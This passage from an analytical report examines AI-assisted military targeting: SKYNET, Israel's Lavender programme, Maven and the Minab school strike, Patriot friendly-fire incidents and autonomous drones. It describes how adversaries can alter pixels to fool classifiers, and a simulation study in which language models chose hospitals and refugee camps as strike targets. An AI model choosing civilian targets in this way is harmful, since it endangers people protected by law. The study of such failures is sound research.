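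The slides don't give the number of real couriers, so the share of flagged phones that belonged to couriers can't be calculated from them. If there were 1,000 courier phones, which may be an overestimate, the program would have found 500 of them. About one in 200 flagged phones would have belonged to a courier at the higher false positive rate, and about one in ten at the lower rate.

The rates are doubtful. A false positive rate of 0.008 per cent is eight of the 100,000 phones in the test, and the program had only seven couriers to learn from. Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the way the NSA trained the program made its results scientifically unsound. In comments in Boing Boing (2016), he added that the program would overlook any terrorist whose habits differed from those of the few in the training data.

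In one notorious result, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The NSA's analysts labelled him on a slide as a member of al-Qaeda who worked for Al Jazeera. A reporter who interviews militants has to travel and make calls much as their couriers do, so the program may have matched the pattern correctly, but the pattern fits both jobs. The schoolteacher who bought the rocket commander's old phone would have the same problem, and tracking his phone more accurately wouldn't help him.

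Ars Technica suggested in 2016 that the SKYNET program might have mislabelled thousands of innocent people and possibly led to their deaths. It noted that American drone strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people in Pakistan since 2004, and quoted a former director of both the NSA and the CIA as saying "we kill people based on metadata".

The slides are poor support for this. They describe a search for couriers, not a list of people to kill. A courier is useful to an intelligence agency mainly because he can be followed to his boss, and killing him would lose that lead. The analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that much remained to be done. They also judged their success partly by how many of the 500 top-scoring phones the NSA had already selected for surveillance, which was 21. A SKYNET score may still have contributed to a strike, but there is no public evidence that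 one did.

An agency would normally combine such a score with other evidence, which can in principle greatly reduce errors. Suppose the 58,500 people listed in the example above went through a second check that also keeps 90 per cent of fighters and wrongly passes 5 per cent of civilians. If the two checks made their mistakes independently, 8,100 fighters and 2,475 civilians would remain, and the share of fighters on the list would rise from 15 to 77 per cent. But the mistakes often aren't independent. Someone who had looked into Zaidan's contacts after seeing his phone's movements, for example, would have found that he knew people in al-Qaeda, because meeting them was part of his job.

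### Disguise and protected emblems

In war, the enemy tries to cause recognition errors. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets at the front because crews camouflage them. He thinks it works better in large offensives, when vehicles are out in the open. Armies also keep modifying their equipment, and Pierson warns that a classifier trained on a fixed set of pictures can quickly become obsolete.

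Besides hiding a vehicle under netting and branches, an opponent can exploit the way a classifier works. The classifier calculates its score from the pixels in a fixed way, so an opponent who has a copy of it, or of a similar one, can work out which small changes to a picture would turn "tank" into "truck". It is harder to get the same effect with paint on a real vehicle, which is seen in changing light and from many angles. Opponents can also use plywood decoys, which are cheaper and are meant to attract fire.

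Camouflage mostly causes the software to miss targets, but it can endanger bystanders when the attacker adjusts to it. If an officer lowers the software's confidence threshold to find more hidden tanks, it will also mistake more tractors for tanks. If fighters start dressing as farmers, developers may retrain the classifier on pictures of them, which puts real farmers at greater risk. Soldiers face the same problem, but the software would apply the change everywhere at once.

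The red cross, red crescent and red crystal mark people and objects protected under the Geneva Conventions, and deliberately attacking those who properly display them is a war crime. Just Security's 2026 article *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that American targeting software may not recognize these emblems. The Pentagon has no specific requirement to test whether it does, and the article judges that the emblems "appear to be absent" from the training pictures or are treated as background. That judgment about the training pictures is an informed guess, because the data are mostly secret and the article cites no measured recognition rate.

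The worry is still reasonable, because aid workers can look a lot like soldiers from above. They drive in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds, use radios heavily and talk regularly with armed groups. A program trained on pictures of military convoys could pick up all of these similarities and miss the markings that identify aid workers. Many aid organizations also use their own logos rather than the protected emblems, so developers have many more markings to cover.

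The article is less convincing when it suggests that an algorithm may have picked out the car in the 2021 Kabul strike because the loading of containers looked like preparations for a car bomb. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, writes that the strike did not use Maven, and people can make that mistake without an algorithm.

The proposed remedy is a pass-or-fail test, which the software fails if it recommends a strike when an emblem is present. The test would be fairly inexpensive and would catch a kind of error that no army has a reason to tolerate. It wouldn't help where an emblem is covered in dust or faces away from the camera. Fighters could also exploit it by illegally painting a red cross on an ammunition truck. But a commander could still order a strike on such a truck after investigating, so withholding the recommendation by default seems a minor drawback.

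### When the model knows what it is choosing

Militaries have also begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, in targeting. In Maven, they mostly help analysts search documents, interpret detections and compare courses of action, while other software labels the images. A language model could therefore recommend the wrong target even when every object has been identified correctly.

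*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 30 simulated crises each in October 2025. In each simulation, one model played all six imaginary nations, which confronted one another over 14 turns in an air conflict in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. On each turn, a nation could choose up to three actions from a list of 30, ranging from diplomatic messages to strikes. The possible targets included a refugee camp, a hospital, a religious gathering and a residential city.

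All three models sometimes chose civilian targets. Gemini chose at least one in 16.7 per cent of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Llama in 66.7 per cent. Gemini averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation and Llama 3.47. The models' choices also grew more harmful as the crises went on. Drinkall used past attacks to estimate how many civilian casualties to expect from a strike on each civilian or dual-use target (such as a bridge or power station). The average estimate for the strikes chosen rose from about 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

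The menu listed the refugee camp as a refugee camp, so the model did not have to identify it from an image. Of the four errors that can affect a strike on a house, this is closest to a wrongful order, and better recognition would not prevent it.

The headline percentages are the share of simulations with at least one civilian strike. Each simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so the percentages don't measure the chance that any given strike is unlawful. Half the actions the models could choose from were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have pushed them towards violence. The casualty figures are rough because each comes from only three historical incidents. The models were also ordinary commercial versions, without the extra training or restrictions that a military might add.

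All three models are now out of date, and the results can't be applied to their successors, which may be better or worse. The large gap between Gemini and Llama suggests that the choice of model matters, and that a military should run such tests on the exact version it means to use. Drinkall also describes a test by Mavi and colleagues, who gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and counted how often they refused. A model could refuse all of those orders and still choose the hospital from a list of options when nobody has told it to. Neither test shows whether the models are worse than officers, and Drinkall recommends giving people the same decisions to find out.

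## What happened to civilians when armies used AI to choose targets?

Two recent wars give more direct evidence of what targeting software does than simulations and test scores can. From October 2023, Israel used AI to list people and buildings to bomb in Gaza, and in 2026 the United States used the Maven Smart System to plan its strikes on Iran. Officers approved the strikes in both wars, so the software was decision support. Most of what the public knows comes from anonymous officers and officials, and both governments dispute or refuse to confirm important parts of it.

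### Scoring the people of Gaza

The fullest account of the Israeli programs is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They described three programs. Lavender marked people as suspected militants. The Gospel marked buildings that the army said militants operated from. "Where's Daddy?" tracked the people on Lavender's list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family's home.

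In earlier wars, the officers said, the army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff first had to cross-check the evidence of a man's rank, find out where he lived and confirm he was there. After Hamas led an attack on southern Israel on October 7, 2023, killing about 1,200 people, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target. It had not routinely tracked junior members and didn't know who most of them were, so it used Lavender to find them.

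Lavender worked much as SKYNET did. Its developers supplied data on known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and the program learned which features they shared. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. The commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, had described such a machine in a 2021 book under a pen name. Its examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, but people fleeing bombardment also change phones and move house.

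Officers had to choose the score at which a person became a target, and they kept changing it. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that superiors shouted for more targets, and that when the list ran out, the army attacked people with lower scores. The list held 37,000 people at its peak. B. also said that the program began to list police officers and civil defence workers when the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly.

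The training data may have caused some of these mistakes. A source who worked with the data science team said the data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. A program trained on their phone records would tend to flag other people with civilian jobs as suspicious.

Less is public about the Gospel. An earlier +972 report, which The Conversation summarizes, said that it produced targets "almost automatically".

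### The 10 per cent error rate

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They judged that 90 per cent were affiliated with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt the list without examining the raw evidence. The 10 per cent error rate is a share of the people listed, not of all civilians in Gaza, so on a list of 37,000 it would come to about 3,700 people.

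That figure is rough. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be from about 7 to 13 per cent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The staff were also checking for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force, so some of the people they counted as correctly identified may not have been fighters. The result applied only to the cut-off score in use at the time. Lowering the cut-off adds people with weaker evidence against them, which would normally raise the error rate.

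The officers said the only human check left for junior targets was making sure that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day. He said he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval".

This check could catch a militant's wife using his phone, but not his son, his brother or a male stranger who had acquired it. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes happened this way, when a militant had passed his phone to another man. The 20-second review would have confirmed the schoolteacher who bought the rocket commander's old phone as a target, and the army would have bombed his house.

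B. still defended the program, for reasons close to Arkin's. He trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." Making killing easier is not clearly an advantage, because reluctance to kill can protect civilians, even though anger can endanger them.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 that it does not use AI to incriminate people, that such tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. It also denied that a kill list of 37,000 people existed.

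The two sides agree more about the technology than about its use. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a program that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, and said the army had used it in 2021. He also said that people, not the program, made the decisions. The main dispute is over how carefully anyone checked the program's results in the autumn of 2023. The accounts of six anonymous officers agree on a good deal, but they aren't enough to settle this.

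### How many bystanders the army accepted

The officers said the army preferred to strike people at home because its surveillance systems could easily link each person to a family house. "Where's Daddy?" and similar programs tracked thousands of people at once. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking list on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

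Sometimes the bomb fell after the targeted man had left, because nobody had checked again that he was there. The software that estimated how many civilians were in each house was also inaccurate, according to +972.

Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the expensive bombs for more important people. These unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house. Two sources said the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks of the war. For some senior commanders it permitted more than 100, and one source said the number was about 300 for Ayman Nofal, who commanded a Hamas brigade.

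American limits in the campaign against Islamic State were much stricter, at least on paper. General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander of that campaign, said that the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level enemy commander was usually zero, and that for Osama bin Laden it would have been 30.

A fixed allowance of civilian deaths is hard to reconcile with the rule of proportionality. Killing a battalion's best rocket engineer gains an army more than killing a recruit, but the reported policy allowed 20 civilian deaths for a recruit, whatever he did. The Israeli military says that it weighs military advantage against civilian harm for each target separately and does not attack when the harm would be excessive.

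If the officers are right, this policy probably killed far more civilians than Lavender's errors did. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 houses that it believes are like this, Lavender is wrong about ten of the men, and everyone inside dies. The bombs kill 90 militants and 1,010 civilians, who are the ten wrongly listed men and the 1,000 people living with the listed men. If Lavender made no errors, the ten men and the 100 people living with them would survive. The other 900 civilians would still die, because the army correctly identified the militants they lived with and accepted that the civilians would be killed too.

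Real bombings are messier than this, and some people survive. The sources also disagree about how long the policy lasted. E. said the mass bombing of junior militants ended after a week or two, mainly to save bombs, while A. said the high allowance applied for most of his service. According to the sources, by April 2024 the army had stopped marking large numbers of junior militants to be bombed in their homes, partly because of American pressure.

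### How many of the dead were fighters?

In August 2025, the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database of named fighters. It listed more than 47,000 members of the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad, and by May 2025 the army had marked about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had by then counted about 53,000 Palestinians killed. Named fighters therefore made up about 17 per cent of the dead, and the reporters inferred that 83 per cent were civilians.

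The Israeli military did not dispute the database's existence when +972 and Local Call asked about it. It later told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect but did not say which ones.

The inference probably overstates the civilian share, because it counts every dead fighter whom Israeli intelligence could not name as a civilian. But the ministry's total leaves out many bodies still under the rubble, and nobody knows how many of those were fighters. Israeli officials have claimed to have killed as many as 20,000 militants. Even if that is true, about 62 per cent of the 53,000 dead were civilians.

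These numbers can't show what AI contributed, because they cover 19 months of air strikes, shelling and ground combat, and Lavender supplied targets for only some of the strikes.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They hit more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

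Maven helped make that pace possible. It combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into a single picture of the battlefield. Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven can also suggest targets, help staff rank them and work out which munitions to use. Its language models include Anthropic's Claude.

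In earlier wars, staff needed hours to list proposed targets and check that they suited the operation's aims. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of that work to several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's internal review who spoke to Bloomberg for a story carried by the Los Angeles Times.

One of the first day's targets was a two-storey building in Minab, a town in southern Iran. It had once been part of a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. According to the Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, Iran had fenced the building off and turned it into a primary school more than ten years earlier. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from local families.

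The change was easy to see. Commercial satellite images show that by about 2017 Iran had walled the school off from the base and given it its own entrances. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* documents that the school also had a website for years.

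An American analyst noticed in 2019 that the building was a school, but recorded this in a system that wasn't connected to the main database staff use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the building several more times without correcting its entry, according to The Decoder. In February 2026 the database therefore still classified the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff entered that classification into Maven along with those of other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

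At about 9:40 that morning, the school's staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and began phoning parents to collect their children. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. Ten minutes later, the boy's father heard the explosions. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles had struck the school and its grounds, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

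The most carefully documented death toll, between 157 and 168, comes from Airwars, a London-based group that tracks civilian harm. It named 157 of the dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. DeCamp (2026) reports in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* that in April the prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers.

Other Iranian counts are higher. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations said at least 175 people had died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). State media reported about 150 deaths by the next day and soon raised the total to 168, according to the Associated Press. But The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* cites state media for 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. Somebody may have mistaken the earlier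 total for the number of children. Iran's government also used the deaths for propaganda, and the country's football team wore "#168" pins at the World Cup. Still, the independent count is not far below the official ones.

### What investigators found

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to the officials who described the internal investigation. The officials blamed a series of smaller failures rather than any single decision. The failures began with the outdated classification and the order to prepare an overwhelming attack in very little time.

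The officials also said that some staff at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven's AI, expecting it to flag old information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users of such tools often come to expect things that are not in the contracts.

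Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, though Central Command's remaining civilian-harm specialist might have provided another check. The teams had lost most of their staff, and officials had decided not to involve them in planning the operation. Such reviews had been routine in recent years but were never compulsory.

Cohen, citing CNN's sources, reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that targeting databases contained warnings that intelligence on some Iranian sites was badly out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed them. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", as they hurried to supply targets for the start of the war. According to The New Arab's summary of CNN's reporting, the warnings were in the Pentagon's own platform for developing targets.

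This is hard to reconcile with the account that staff waited for a warning that never came. Both could be true if the warnings appeared in a system the staff weren't looking at, or if commanders dismissed them before the target reached the staff who trusted Maven. The difference matters because engineers can fix a missing alert but mostly can't stop people from ignoring one.

The United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran reported in September 2026 that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. According to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission said that American forces had intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but did not verify it adequately. The mission judged that the forces knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian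 building and acted recklessly.

*UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) explains that the mission also rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base had gone astray. The missiles hit the building American forces had aimed at, so a more accurate weapon would have made no difference. The mission came to a similar conclusion about a strike that killed or injured 22 civilians at a sports centre in Lamerd. Central Command denies attacking the city that day.

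The Pentagon has not published its findings on the strike, though an investigating officer submitted a first version to Central Command in April. By early July, the Pentagon had not ordered the usual in-depth intelligence review, according to Cohen's sources, although a US official said the separate investigation was meant to replace it. In October, officials planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. After the elections, on November 22, the causes of the strike were still officially unexplained, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item relaying reporting by The Atlantic. By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the 2021 Kabul drone strike in less than a month.

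In November, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that every operation under his command had been lawful and called claims of civilian harm "slander" (Turse, *Debunking Pete Hegseth’s Bullshit Impeachment Defense*, 2026). That month, an impeachment resolution that cited the Minab strike fell eight votes short of reaching the House floor (Mother Jones, *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year*, 2026). President Trump had said in the summer that he did not think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

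### Software, stale data or haste?

Albergotti argued in March 2026 that people, not AI, were to blame for Minab. His sources, who included former military officials, thought the compound had probably been on a target list that analysts had built over decades. He wrote that AI mostly helps the military find unknown or moving targets, whereas the compound was fixed and already on file. He thought AI would have been unlikely to make the mistake. A program that compared old and new satellite images could have detected the new walls, and an ordinary internet search would have found the school.

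He is right that the error began with people, who correctly classified the site as a naval building and then failed to update the record when that changed. No public evidence suggests that an image classifier mislabelled the school, so Maven's poor recognition scores have little to do with this case. Target data was also out of date before Maven. According to The Decoder, American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old.

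Later evidence partly supports his claim that AI could have helped. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said they had already caught some. Nobody has shown that they would have flagged the school. They might well have done so with access to the 2019 note or recent images, but if they could read only the main database, they would have found an entry for a naval facility with no apparent inconsistencies.

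After Albergotti wrote, officials described the investigation to Bloomberg and listed over-reliance on AI among the failures, which weakens his headline. The Arms Control Association reports that critics blame over-reliance on AI for targeting errors across the Iran campaign, and Woodcock and Dorsey treat the Minab strike as one example of how AI-enabled targeting strains the law of war. On this view, the software can do harm even when it makes no mistake, because it produces targets faster than people can check them.

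Speed alone doesn't force anyone to skip a check, though. A team that saves five hours on a list by using Maven could spend them looking at recent pictures of each building. The administration instead wanted a huge number of attacks on the first day, and commanders used the saved time to add more targets. Without Maven, they might have attacked fewer sites, or they might have rushed just as much and checked even less. The Guard's navy was a high priority for them, so the school could easily have been on a shorter list too, although analysts would have had more time to look at it.

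The staff cuts are also an uncertain cause, because a civilian-harm review might not have raised doubts about the site. The Pentagon's no-strike list is a better reason to blame the cuts. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told the Associated Press that the centre was updating the list until Hegseth cut its staff. He also said that the list was already known to be out of date, so the cuts stopped the centre from fixing the problem but did not create it.

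A human record-keeping error probably put the school on the list, and haste, misplaced trust in Maven and ignored warnings kept it there. Correcting the database entry would almost certainly have prevented the strike, whatever software the military used. It is unclear whether removing Maven would have prevented it. The outdated entry is therefore the better-established cause, but the software may also have contributed, because an army that can process a thousand targets in a day will also attack more of the targets listed by mistake.

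Albergotti compares military AI with self-driving cars, which he says have fewer fatal accidents than human drivers, but he warns that automation could in the worst case "make deadly errors at scale". The comparison is weak because faster targeting has led armies to strike far more often, while safer cars don't usually make people drive much more.

### How policy changes the harm per strike

Comparing campaigns that differ only in their software would be the best way to measure AI's share of the harm. No such pair exists, but some comparisons involve roughly the same software under different rules.

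The American campaigns in Yemen are a fairly close example of armies using AI to choose targets. Central Command said in early 2024, under President Biden, that it had used AI to find rocket launchers there belonging to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of the country. The Trump administration began a heavier campaign against the Houthis in March 2025. Airwars counted at least 224 civilians killed in the 52 days of that campaign, compared with 258 over the previous 23 years of American attacks in Yemen.

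Part of the increase came from the number of strikes. The Pentagon said it had hit more than 1,000 targets in the 2025 campaign, which works out to about 22 civilian deaths per 100 targets. There is no comparable rate for the 23-year total, because it combines the 2024 strikes on the Houthis with drone attacks on al-Qaeda members and ground raids.

On April 17, 2025, American aircraft bombed the fuel port of Ras Isa to cut off the Houthis' fuel and income. Airwars counted 84 civilians killed there, more than a third of the campaign's total. Without that attack, the rate would have been about 14 civilian deaths for every 100 targets instead of 22. The planners knew that Ras Isa was a port, so better target recognition would not have saved the people working there.

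The Gaza officers described a similar effect within a single campaign. B. said that after the first week the army cut the number of civilian deaths it would accept per junior militant from 15 to five. That made it "really difficult for us to attack", because officers could no longer bomb a house when the whole family was at home. The army then raised the limit again.

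## What has happened when weapons chose their own targets?

Apart from mines, air-defence systems have the longest record of choosing their own targets. A ballistic missile can arrive too fast for a crew to decide whether to fire, so some systems have a mode in which the computer fires by itself. The best-documented failures involve the Patriot, a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots destroyed two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

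John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked with the Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

Engineers adapted the Patriot missile system's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where friendly aircraft also fly and radar tracks are much easier to misidentify. At first the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, which left the Army very confident in it.

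### The Tornado

Early on March 23, 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot battery's screen had shown the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. It analysed speed, range, altitude and angle of descent, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. Its rules for classifying missiles had to cover anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were very broad, and a jet coming in to land could meet them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was likely to use.

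Allied aircraft carry a device that identifies them as friendly by answering a coded radio query. If the Tornado's device had answered, the computer would not have classified the plane as a missile. The device had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler code, but the battery could not check for it because its equipment did not have that code loaded. The battery's crew also had poor information about what else was in the air because their communications gear was still on its way from the United States.

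The crew had about a minute to decide, and they launched. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice at recognizing false alarms. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed.

The Tornado shootdown was only partly a case of a weapon choosing its own target. The software classified the object, and the crew, who had almost no other information, launched the missile based on that classification.

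US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed device on the plane. It found no negligence by the missile crew and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British explanation is more useful because electronics will fail in any war, and the broad rules made an ordinary fault fatal.

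### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that someone would check again before a launcher fired. On April 2, a Patriot still shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. There are two accounts of how it happened.

In Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, meaning only that they should prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor then switched on its seeker to look for the nonexistent missile and found the jet.

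The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a Central Command summary in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile. Because their reports agreed, the operators became increasingly sure of them. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched, so by this account neither launch was accidental.

If Hawley is right, nobody decided to shoot, and the standby rule meant to add a human check triggered the launch. If Central Command is right, people gave the order after being misled by reports that seemed to confirm one another. Hawley knew the system and the investigators well, but his version appeared 14 years after the event. His earlier report, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), describes the jet as misclassified, which is closer to Central Command's version. In both accounts, the system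 reported a missile where there was none.

### Two wrong targets out of eleven

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the campaign. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were allied aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes.

The same system looks much better when its errors are measured against all friendly flights. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights in the 30-day campaign. Patriots shot down two of them, or one in 20,500, which is a false positive rate of about 0.005 per cent. Almost a fifth of the targets were still friendly, because there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. The rate is rough, because some flights never came near a Patriot and others passed several.

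The Patriots also engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

The Army had good reason to expect the mistakes. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but Hawley found that this information never reached crew training. He had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Army admitted in a briefing, described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened officers' ability to track everything else in the sky. The Army's board of inquiry judged the system too lethal for crews with such limited training.

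After the second shoot-down, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriots launched nothing more in that campaign and so hit no more friendly aircraft. But the restriction also removed much of the protection for troops on the ground, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission. Hawley thinks it was lucky that Iraq fired no more of them at the defended areas.

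The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. The Army later added oversight and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

### When the computer was right

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Arkin uses the case to illustrate how people fit new information to what they already expect. The ship's computerized defence system, Aegis, reportedly showed an aircraft flying at about 400 miles an hour, at 12,000 feet and climbing, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The crew, who had just been fighting Iranian gunboats, believed it was descending towards them at fighter speed. The Los Angeles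 Times' *Tragedy Without Blame* points out that at least one other American ship nearby had the same information and read it correctly.

The Patriot crews trusted a computer that was wrong, while the Vincennes crew misread one that was largely right. Ordering crews to trust the computer more would have helped on the Vincennes but done harm in Kuwait.

A fully automatic Vincennes might have spared the airliner if its rules had required a target to be fast and descending. But the false report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before the captain fired, when he already had permission to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the crew would have treated the plane as a potential threat even without a separate mistaken report about its identification signal. Software programmed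 to treat unidentified aircraft as hostile could have read the altitude correctly and still fired.

American forces still shoot at their own aircraft. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that after the cruiser Gettysburg shot down a Navy jet in December 2024, investigators blamed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026) reports that friendly fire also brought down three F-15s early in the 2026 war with Iran. On December 4, an F-16 pilot had to eject because of what Central Command calls "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. Neither report describes a weapon that chose its own target, so these incidents are evidence about people rather than autonomous weapons.

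### Drones in Libya and near Bakhmut

There is much less evidence on drones. In 2021, a United Nations panel said that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, may have attacked autonomously in Libya the year before. The Ukrainian news site Glavcom notes that nobody confirmed any deaths from such an attack. A drone that can search for targets by itself can also fly under an operator's control, so its presence on a battlefield doesn't show whether the drone or the operator chose the target. The Libyan case is too uncertain to count as a success or a failure.

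A Ukrainian test in 2024 is only slightly better attested. New Scientist reported it on June 10, 2026, in *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who founded the drone company Aero Center and supplied the technology. He said a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar during a counteroffensive. They flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model looked for targets and attacked them. The operators had no video and no way to intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* in Tom's Hardware.

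The unit then sent piloted drones to look at the area. Kokhanovskyy said the targets included "a couple of soldiers" and a truck. No recording of the attack exists, and he did not supervise the test himself, according to HuffPost Greece. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls the account, "if true," the most concrete confirmation yet that a machine had killed people on its own decision.

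A battle was going on, so something else could have killed the soldiers before the piloted drones arrived. Even if the quadcopters killed them, the inspection could not establish whether one of the soldiers was trying to surrender. It also did not establish what each of the ten drones attacked, and a drone that flew into a bush would have left little to find.

The unit relied mainly on its choice of area to avoid hitting civilians, as in the American planners' idea of clearing merchant ships from part of the Pacific. The test is therefore little evidence of whether the software could tell a soldier from a farmer, because its users apparently did not use it for that.

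Kokhanovskyy called the test a one-off. Ukraine's rules require a person to confirm the target, but he says the government is discussing with companies whether to relax them.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

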